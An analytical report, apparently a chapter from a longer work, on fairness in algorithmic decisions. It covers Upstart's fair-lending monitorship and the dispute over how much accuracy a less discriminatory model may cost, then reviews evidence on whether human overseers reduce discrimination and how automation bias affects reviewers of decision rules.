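Upstart runs a platform that banks and investors use to make consumer loans. Its model predicts whether applicants will default or repay early, partly from information about their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders who used such information could charge graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax serve as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

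Upstart changed one part of the model before any testing began. It had grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores, and it now grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also began to compare colleges with one another if at least 80% of their students belong to one racial minority. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. This comes closer than any other change in the two cases to a reviewer rewriting a particular rule for a stated reason.

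Upstart gave the monitor, Relman Colfax, access to loan data and details of its model, under safeguards that slowed the work. Relman Colfax had to estimate applicants' race, and its estimates for some groups, including Native Americans, were too unreliable to use. It did not examine marketing, so it would have missed any discrimination in who heard about the loans. The public reports leave out the approval rates and many other results as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how large the disparities were.

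### The measures and what they showed

For approvals, the monitor used the selection-rate ratio, with a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. A statistically significant ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for a fairer model. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation among all applicants and looked for results above 0.30.

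The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still below it a year later, according to the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). Women, and later Hispanic applicants, also had lower approval rates than the groups they were compared with, but not by enough to cross the threshold. No difference in interest rates crossed it either.

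The monitor also tested for proxies and found no attribute that was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. In the narrow legal sense used here, a close proxy is an attribute that is useful to the model only or mainly because it correlates with a protected attribute. Rule 2 in the earlier loan example (renting with a short stay) might well pass this test because it helps predict default, although it causes the whole gap between the groups. The monitor could not test whether harmless-looking attributes formed a proxy when the model combined them.

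Some attributes did predict whether an applicant was 62 or older. Lenders often deal with this by capping measures of time. For example, a model that treats all credit accounts open for ten years or more alike is less able to distinguish a 50-year-old from a 70-year-old. Upstart made its capping practice a formal policy and tightened it on the monitor's advice.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

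US law has traditionally judged a model with unequal results by three questions: whether it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether it serves a legitimate business need and, if it does both, whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need just as well. Relman Colfax assumed that Upstart's model served a legitimate business need and focused mostly on the third question.

A program searched for alternatives automatically by trying many combinations of the model's existing attributes and adjusting the training settings. It measured each new model's error and its effect on every group. The monitor would not recommend an alternative that created a new significant disparity for another group, worsened an existing one or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. Amsterdam had no such safeguard for parents when it corrected its model for nationality.

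Most of the alternatives were too inaccurate or no fairer. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model, using the company's measure of error, whose exact definition is confidential.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error (points) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

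Models 2 and 4 would both have raised the approval ratio for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, which suggests that Model 2 would not have. Upstart would have gained directly from either model because it earns a fee on each loan, while its partners stood to lose.

The profit figures probably exaggerate that loss, because they are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were correct. An applicant whom that model wrongly rates as too risky therefore counts as a bad loan when an alternative model approves them. Relman Colfax found that all three models predicted too many defaults, though Model 4 predicted the fewest. It also found that Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default. Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

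### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

The dispute was about whether Model 2's extra 4.8 points of error mattered. Upstart tests a model by dividing its loan records into $k$ parts, training on all but one, measuring the error on the part left out, and repeating this until it has used each part once. If the errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is roughly

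$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With five parts, this came to 10 points for the existing model. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it chose that model, so it should also accept a fairer model whose average error was no more than 10 points higher. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

Upstart wanted to compare the two models part by part. An invented example shows why this can give a different answer:

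| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Alternative's error | 84 | 96 | 105 | 114 | 126 | 105 |

The alternative is worse than the existing model on every part, by 4 to 6 points, and the standard error of the average difference is less than half a point. It still falls within the monitor's range because the existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from some parts being harder to predict than others, which affects both models equally.

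Upstart's comparison is therefore the better way to tell whether an alternative is less accurate. The monitor's range also narrows as the lender tests more thoroughly. With the 15 or more parts that Upstart normally uses, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just pass. A lender shouldn't be able to avoid a fairer model by measuring its existing one more precisely.

A real loss of accuracy can still be too small to matter, and the monitor has the stronger case on this point. Upstart generally did not replace a model for an improvement of less than one point. In one test, the monitor trained a model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the model's on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the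 newer data. The test is only suggestive, because the monitor had used later records, including the test loans, to choose the alternative's attributes. A trial of Model 2 on some new applicants would have given better evidence, though full results would have taken years because the loans ran for three or five years.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. Instead, it asked the company to apply the same method to later versions. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart accepted nearly everything else. It agreed to test for unequal results before every update, to search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90 and to protect other groups in the search. But it refused the accuracy standard, arguing that its business depends on investors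 who are very sensitive to accuracy.

The monitor warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because its existing model was built to maximize accuracy. Its testing would then risk becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. The company also planned to reserve its newest search technique mostly for ratios below 0.80, because of the cost. It proposed a separate programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved.

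Relman Colfax based its standard on what a court might require if lenders could be held liable for unequal results. US credit rules dropped that liability in July 2026, so unless courts decide otherwise, a lender in Upstart's position now has much less legal reason to give up any accuracy for a fairer model.

### Who had the power to change the model

In both cases the organisation that owned the model made the final decisions, and Relman Colfax and the Participation Council could only advise. Relman Colfax had more influence over details than the Participation Council, probably because it had access to the data, the support of two advocacy groups and an agreement to publish. Amsterdam's elected council had little part in the decision to test Smart Check. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, after years of work and shortly before the pilot.

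Amsterdam heard from benefit recipients directly, while advocacy groups spoke for Upstart's borrowers. Only the groups took part in negotiations. The recipients, however, could argue that the city should not score people at all, an objection outside the monitor's remit. To have real influence, affected people would need to decide something, such as which groups to test or whether a pilot may begin.

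Amsterdam tested its reweighted model on live applications and found that the correction had failed. Upstart's monitor tested its alternatives only on past data. Amsterdam's model had also looked fair on past data, so nobody can be confident that Model 2 would have kept its advantage in use.

In both cases the main correction was automatic, and no panel of caseworkers or loan officers went through the rules one by one, so neither case tests expert correction as the earlier sections describe it. Two cases are also too few to show how often reviews succeed, particularly since both organisations were unusually open. Relman Colfax suspects that many other companies would have refused to share as much as Upstart did. An organisation with a worse model has more reason to refuse, so the typical unreviewed model may be less fair than these two.

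The Upstart dispute might have been avoidable. The monitor had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but the parties started work without agreeing whether a small loss of predictiveness was acceptable. By the time they argued about it, they knew which models would qualify under each answer.

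## Do people who oversee a model's decisions reduce discrimination?

In Amsterdam's pilot, an employee checked every application that the model flagged. The EU's AI Act likewise requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. Research on whether overseers reduce discrimination has produced mixed results. Overseers seem to have reduced it in two American child-protection agencies and increased it in Kentucky's courts.

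Most of this evidence is about people who oversee single cases, not people who review rules. Some of it applies to both, since a reviewer can have the same prejudices as an overseer and the same employer to please. But an overseer often has information about the applicant that the model lacks. Overseers also differ from one another in how often they follow a model, which alone can create a gap between groups. The cases closest to a review of rules are Kentucky and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where officials applied a general rule on top of a model's scores.

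### Choosing a comparison

Suppose a bank's loan officers, working alone, have a selection-rate gap of 10 percentage points between groups A and B. The gap is 20 points for the bank's model alone and 14 for officers who see its recommendations. The officers' review narrows the model's gap by 6 points, but the gap is still 4 points wider than if they had worked without the model. To detect both effects, a study has to compare the officers' assisted decisions with the model's decisions and with those the officers make alone.

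A bank deciding whether to buy a model should compare officers alone with officers who use the model. A bank that already has a model and wants to save the cost of the officers should compare the model alone with the model and officers together. Lawmakers who require oversight assume that organisations will use models anyway, so the case for such laws depends on the second comparison.

Both comparisons are hard to make well. "Officers alone" usually means officers a few years earlier, when the applicants and the bank's policies may have been different. "The model alone" is usually a simulation, because few agencies let a model decide by itself. Researchers take old scores, apply a cutoff and count whom the model would have selected. They can calculate a selection-rate gap this way, but not how those people would have fared under a different decision.

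### An experiment on hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran in Italy and Germany in 2023. It had three stages:

1. 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood for performance in a job. They also received a loan of play money that tripled in value, and chose how much to return to the lender.
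2. The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used sex, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models used the same facts except sex and nationality.
3. 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

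Professionals with an AI saw its grade for each attribute and an overall grade for each applicant. They also knew which kind of AI they had, because the researchers warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, and the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI's advice, the professionals showed no preference for women but still favoured Germans over Italians. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. With its advice, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

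They did this even though they followed the advice only loosely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their behavior as algorithm aversion, the rejection of useful advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias.

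Even advice that people mostly disregard can reverse their bias if it nearly always favours the same group. Suppose that, without advice, professionals choose the woman in 52% of pairs with one man and one woman, and that a recommendation makes them five percentage points more likely to choose the recommended applicant. If the AI recommends the man in nine pairs out of ten, the woman's share falls to $0.9 \times 47\% + 0.1 \times 57\% = 48\%$. No professional would notice such a small change in their own 12 choices.

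The experiment compared people who decided alone with people who had an AI, and by that measure oversight failed to stop the generic AI from causing discrimination. No group had the AI decide alone. If one had, the overseers would probably have discriminated much less than the AI, because they followed it so loosely that they could pass on only part of its strong bias. Gaudeul and colleagues are right that oversight did not prevent discrimination, but it may well have reduced it.

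The "fair" AI was also fair only in the narrow sense that it did not use sex or nationality directly. The researchers first tried bias-correction software, but could not get satisfactory results for both attributes together, so they deleted both columns. They kept income, which could act as a proxy for sex. If it did, some of the overseers' apparent resistance to a fair AI could have been resistance to a biased one.

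### Child-protection workers in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, the county's hotline workers have used the model mentioned earlier, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The tool gives a risk score from 1 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The simulation of the tool's decisions counted every child with a score of 15 or more as investigated. Workers see these scores labelled as high risk.

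Soon afterwards, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors in identifying individual children and sent them a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with the corrected data. The table gives the shares of Black and white children who were investigated and the gap between them in percentage points.

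| | Original data | Gap | Corrected data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 11.3 | 50.5% and 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 71.0% and 51.0% | 20.0 | 67.9% and 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 9.0 | 50.2% and 43.1% | 7.1 |

In both datasets, the gap was less than half as large for workers with the tool as for the tool alone. But in the corrected data, the workers' gap was nearly the same as before they had the tool. One possibility, which Cheng and colleagues mention, is that workers disregarded a tool that would have made their decisions much less equal. Another is that the score prompted workers to think about their own biases.

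The corrected data raise a new problem with the simulation. The tool alone would have selected 59% of Black and white children combined for investigation, while the workers selected only 47%, and the racial gap can depend on how many children are selected. The published totals for each risk band allow other cutoffs to be tested. The gap would be 11.7 percentage points if only children in the tool's top band were investigated, and 13.9 points if everyone at medium risk or above were. Both are well above the workers' gap of 7.1 points, so the main finding holds.

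The finding about accuracy did not hold in the corrected data. The tool alone had originally been right more often than the workers who used it (51.0% against 46.5%), but after the correction it was right less often (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure was also doubtful, because it counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone reported the family again, and an investigation can itself lead to foster care.

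A smaller gap doesn't show that the workers used good judgement. If they had tossed a coin for every child, the gap would have been zero. The totals in the original data imply the following rates, which separate the workers' choices from the tool's:

| Tool's recommendation | Black children investigated | White children investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 69% | 65% |
| Do not investigate | 45% | 40% |

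Whatever the tool recommended, workers investigated Black children slightly more often than white children. The overall gap was still smaller than the tool's, because its recommendations were very unequal and workers often departed from them in both directions. If workers had treated Black and white children with the same recommendation alike, the gap would have been about five points instead of nine. This doesn't prove that workers were biased, since children with the same recommendation can have different scores and very different allegations. But it suggests that workers narrowed the gap largely by relying less on the tool, rather than by picking out the Black children it had scored too high.

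The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and too little to the present allegation. In one case a child scored 20, the maximum, but was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating. Five caseworkers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place about three years after the decisions, and the researchers had shown the workers figures on the disparities before asking about fairness.

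### When less discretion narrowed the gap

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies the same tool over a longer period and points to a different cause. It uses records from 2010 to 2020 to compare workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool's introduction reduced this difference by 3.3 points, or 31%.

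The gap fell most among children with the highest scores, by 6.0 points, or 65%. The county investigated these cases by default, and only a supervisor could override that. The default raised investigation rates in this group, so the gap must have narrowed because the rate rose more for white children than for Black children. The tool therefore helped to equalise treatment partly by bringing more white families under investigation, which is fairer only if those investigations were justified.

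Some evidence suggests that they were. Among reports that workers chose not to investigate, the share that led to a child entering foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The share of investigations that found nothing to substantiate the report also fell for both groups.

The default to investigate very high-scoring cases unless a supervisor objects is itself a decision rule, so it is better evidence of what a reviewer might achieve than the overrides are. The default also reduced differences between workers. Among 29 call screeners with enough cases before and after, those with unusually large racial gaps moved closer to the rest.

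The study has weaknesses. Two of its three authors helped develop the tool. The overall gap widened again in later years, although the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Because the county introduced the tool for everyone at once, researchers can't completely rule out that something else changed at the same time.

Cheng and colleagues found that workers using the tool were fairer than the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers before and after they had the tool, and their results suggest that workers may have been fairer with it. The two studies seem to disagree about whether discretion is good or bad, but both results can be true if the tool is more unequal than the workers overall and still corrects some of their worst inconsistencies.

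### A randomised trial

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, which avoids mistaking other changes over time for the tool's effect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score.

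The researchers measured the children's later hospital visits, which are a better test than the agency's own records because the workers' decisions do not directly determine them. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Teams that could see the score did not investigate more families overall.

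Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with low risk scores than other children with low scores. With it, they investigated both groups at similar rates. The tool probably did narrow the gap, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black and some of the groups behind these figures had little more than 20 children.

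The gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, between boys and girls, and between ethnic groups also shrank by half or more, but not by enough to rule out chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result here, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how a statistical command combined their estimates.

The law did not allow a group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers simulated one:

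1. They ranked the children whose teams had no tool by risk score and assumed an investigation for the top 30%, which matched the real rate.
2. Where the tool and the team would have made the same decision, they used the child's actual outcome.
3. Where the team had investigated and the tool would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This assumption favours the tool.
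4. Where the tool would have investigated and the team had not, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, and tried a wide range of values for it.

Even with these generous assumptions, the tool alone did no better than teams with the tool, whatever realistic benefit an investigation was assumed to have. The difference between them was within the range of chance. The tool alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, and the researchers found no sign that this would have protected those children better.

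The teams were no more likely to investigate children with high scores when they could see the scores, but their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. The researchers think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the current allegation. The investigators, who did not normally see the score, found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool and 6% when it did not. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

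### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Evidence from the courts is older and less encouraging. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, and by 2011 its judges saw a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The predictions stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could isolate the effect of the recommendation. Judges made this lenient decision 50% more often, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points.

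However, Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

This can create a large racial gap even if every judge treats the two groups alike. Suppose two judges each have 100 defendants with the same score and are lenient to 30% of each group. The first judge has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second has 20 white and 80 Black defendants. If the first judge follows the new recommendation and becomes lenient to 60% of each group, while the second changes nothing, the overall leniency rate rises to 54% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants. An auditor who examined each judge's decisions separately would find no racial gap.

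According to Cheng and colleagues, an earlier version of this research, from 2019, found that Kentucky judges made more racially unequal decisions with the recommendations than before they had them, and that these decisions were also more unequal than the recommendations themselves.

Judges also disregarded much of the advice. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that after the state made risk assessment mandatory, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Lenient decisions rose more than releases did, perhaps because many of the defendants who benefited would otherwise have paid for their release.

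In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores influenced sentences but that judges systematically departed from the associated recommendations, which suggests that they had other goals. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment, although the state had introduced the scores partly to reduce it. The abstract of a talk by Stevenson, in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), adds that there were racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them, so following the recommendations strictly would not have removed the disparity either.

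Online experiments have had similar results. According to Cheng and colleagues, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk have used their discretion over a model's predictions in racially biased ways. Grimon and Mills question whether online experiments, such as Green and Chen's in 2019, apply to complicated decisions in social policy. The participants are not usually experts, and their choices affect no one.

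All of these tools gave overseers a score, a grade or a short recommendation. None could generate a long justification for its output, as current language models can. Overseers may find a fluent explanation more persuasive than a number, so adherence to a language model's recommendations may be higher than the low rates found in these studies.

### When discretion helps

The table compares people who used a model with people alone and with the model alone, in the studies that allow at least one of these comparisons.

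| | Against people alone | Against the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and lending, generic AI | Worse for women | Probably better |
| Allegheny County, corrected data | About the same | Much better |
| Allegheny County, 2010–2020 | Better | Not studied |
| Colorado trial | Better for Black children, in a small sample | Better, in a simulation |
| Kentucky bail | Worse | Worse |

These studies differ in whether the overseers knew anything that the model didn't. In the Commission's experiment they didn't, because the researchers had limited the models to the facts that the professionals saw. Professionals who overruled the AI were weighing the same facts differently. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova set up a similar situation for 292 students, who used short profiles to predict other people's results in a mathematics test. The students' adjustments made the recommended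 estimates less accurate. That study did not measure discrimination, but overseers who can't improve on a model's accuracy have little justification for treating people differently than the model does.

The child-protection workers did have extra information, because they knew what the caller had alleged. The Colorado agency had deliberately kept this out of its tool so that workers would still have something to contribute. In Allegheny County, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, an earlier study by De-Arteaga and others found that workers were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. Presumably the workers could tell that something was wrong because they had looked at the family's records themselves.

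Extra information doesn't guarantee a good result. Judges also know things about a defendant that a score leaves out. In health care, Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that an algorithm was less likely to refer Black patients to extra-care programmes than white patients who were equally sick. Albright recounts that the company responsible replied that the algorithm's recommendation was only one of many things staff considered. Grimon and Mills count this study among those in which experts partly made up for a model's bias. But a hospital can't assume that partial correction is enough, and Albright's results show that a recommendation can influence decisions a good deal even when the decision-maker has plenty of other information.

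Overseers' own preferences also affect decisions. Before the professionals made any choices, Gaudeul and colleagues asked them which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences predicted the professionals' choices just as strongly with an AI as without one. Removing bias from a model therefore leaves the overseer's bias in place, and giving a biased overseer the final say can undo the correction. An organisation that has its rules reviewed should measure the final decisions, after any overrides, as well as the model's output.

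Deciding in a group may reduce the influence of any one person's preferences. In both child-protection agencies, several people were usually involved in a decision, whereas judges and the professionals in the Commission's experiment decided alone. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams made more equal decisions with the tool on some measures, although team sizes were not randomly assigned.

A Kentucky judge may face public blame if a defendant they release commits a violent crime, while few people notice an unnecessary detention. Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges because they could share the blame with the legislature that had designed it. Judges in more racially mixed places may have expected less of this protection, which would explain why they followed the recommendation less often. If so, they hadn't misunderstood the score, and training them to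 understand it better would not have closed the gap.

The incentives in the Commission's experiment may have encouraged discrimination. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who performed well, and the hiring model that used sex and nationality was more accurate than the one that didn't (91.3% against 84.5%). In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Loan officers whose bank rewards them only for avoiding defaults would probably do the same.

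Rules about overrides also change incentives. In Allegheny County, supervisors had to document their reasons for not investigating a child in the top band, and they still declined to investigate 21% of those children. The requirement probably made them think harder about overriding the model, but it did not make them follow it every time. An organisation could require written reasons only for the overrides that its measurements suggest it should discourage, such as when an officer refuses someone the model would have accepted.

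Feedback is the condition with the least evidence. The professionals in the Commission's follow-up interviews complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Call screeners in Allegheny County did not learn what happened to the families either, at least before the tool was introduced. The Commission's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible, but none of these studies compared overseers who got feedback with overseers who didn't. The tool's benefit stayed about the same through most of the Colorado trial, so practice without feedback doesn't seem to have made the teams better at using it.

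A bank could cheaply test whether feedback changes its loan officers' decisions. Every three months, it could show a random half of the officers how often they had overridden the model in each direction for each group, then compare the two halves' later decisions. It would need many officers because their decisions vary so much, and it would have to pool results across officers to detect a pattern like the one in Kentucky, where the gap was between judges rather than within any one judge's decisions.

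## Automation bias in reviewers, and how to tell a real review from a nominal one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what the system does not flag. It can turn a review of decision rules into a formality, in which reviewers read every rule, approve nearly all of them and leave the unfair ones in place. The records of such a review look the same as those of one in which competent reviewers found little to object to, so an organisation needs a way to tell the two apart.

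### Why reviewers let unfair rules through

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated systems have led to both in aviation and in monitoring tasks. Suppose a program highlights every lending rule that mentions sex or race. A reviewer who skips Rule 2 of the loan example (refuse renters with under two years at the address) because it is not highlighted makes an error of omission. If the program recommends keeping Rule 2 and the reviewer agrees without thinking, the reviewer makes an error of commission.

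Objecting also tends to take more work than agreeing. A reviewer can approve a rule with one click, but may have to explain an objection, propose a replacement and defend it in a meeting. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people in the United States. Each person checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, with some deliberate errors, but presented them as an AI's work. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

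The people who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, and were right slightly more often overall (68% against 66%). That advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. This reluctance is still a problem in a fairness review, because keeping an unfair rule usually does more harm than questioning a fair one.

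The kind of error mattered much more than the extra typing. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by applying the definitions in their instructions. An unfair proxy resembles this last kind of error because nothing in the rule's wording looks wrong. The experiment had no group that worked without AI figures, so it can't show how many of these errors people missed because of automation bias and how many because the task was hard.

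People may also accept advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. In an experiment on predictions of teachers' performance, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. This is a serious problem for review because a model trained on prejudiced decisions will contain rules that seem reasonable to reviewers who share the prejudice.

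Repeated review adds another risk. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, describe "customisation bias", in which people trust a system too much because they mistake its output for a reflection of their own knowledge. Reviewers who edited the rules in round one may therefore be too lenient in judging the new model in round two. Adding a new reviewer each round would be a simple precaution, although nobody seems to have tested it.

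### When a readable model hides its mistakes

Reviewers can't check rules they can't read, but seeing how a model works can distract people from its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports four experiments in which people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, which included adding $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions.

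The models overpriced apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the clearest test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had a model tended to overprice it compared with people who had none. Those who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result. The model helped people price ordinary apartments, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

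Two changes removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they saw any of the model's. The people with the formula then corrected its large errors as well as the others did. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the difference between people with and without the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect the formula had overloaded people with numbers and kept them from noticing the unusual number of bathrooms.

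The participants were laypeople estimating prices from a formula, so the results may not carry over fully to experts who judge whether rules are fair. They do suggest showing reviewers whom a rule affects. A lender who sees Rule 2 with its weight, coverage and accuracy may study those figures and never ask who rents. A line stating that 150 of the 200 people the rule refuses belong to group B would serve the same purpose as the red message. But reviewers may then pay less attention to rules without a message. The fourth experiment couldn't test for this, because participants who were shown messages saw one for every unusual apartment.

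### Are experts less prone to it?

Experts on realistic tasks may be less inclined to accept whatever a system recommends. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment also followed their models only loosely.

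Ziadeh and Knoche compared 37 user studies of AI assistance and found conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias, even among systems that all suggested one option for a person to accept or reject. They blame many of the contradictions in the field on vague descriptions of the task, artificial settings and too few tests with the people who would use the system. Expertise on a familiar task seems to offer some protection, but an organisation can't assume that its own experts are protected.

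Independence from the system is also not enough to make someone a good reviewer. The police officers' habits would protect the public from a faulty recommendation that clashed with their experience, but not from one that matched a prejudice. The officers might also ignore a fair system that contradicted them. Experts reviewing rules are likely to notice a rule that contradicts what they know, as the clinicians did with the intensive-care records, but they are much more likely to miss one that agrees with a mistaken belief they hold.

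### Reluctance and lack of ability

A reviewer who raises few objections may be unable to recognise unfair rules, or may recognise them but hesitate to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each rule gives the reviewer an impression of unfairness, that this impression is stronger on average for unfair rules, and that the reviewer flags every rule whose impression exceeds a threshold.

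If the impressions follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between the averages for unfair and fair rules measures the reviewer's sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of unfair rules that the reviewer flags, and $F$ is the share of fair rules flagged. The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. The threshold, measured from the average impression of a fair rule, is $-z(F)$.

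Suppose three reviewers each read the same 100 rules, of which 10 are unfair:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair rules flagged, of 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair rules flagged, of 90 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Rules judged correctly | 87 | 91 | 84 |
| Sensitivity | 1.53 | 1.49 | 0.76 |
| Threshold | 1.28 | 2.01 | 1.28 |

Reviewer 2 is almost as good as Reviewer 1 at telling unfair rules from fair ones, but catches half as many unfair rules because Reviewer 2 needs a much stronger impression that a rule is unfair before objecting. With Reviewer 1's threshold, Reviewer 2 would catch about 58% of the unfair rules. Reviewer 3 catches three unfair rules, the same number as Reviewer 2, but is worse at telling them from fair ones.

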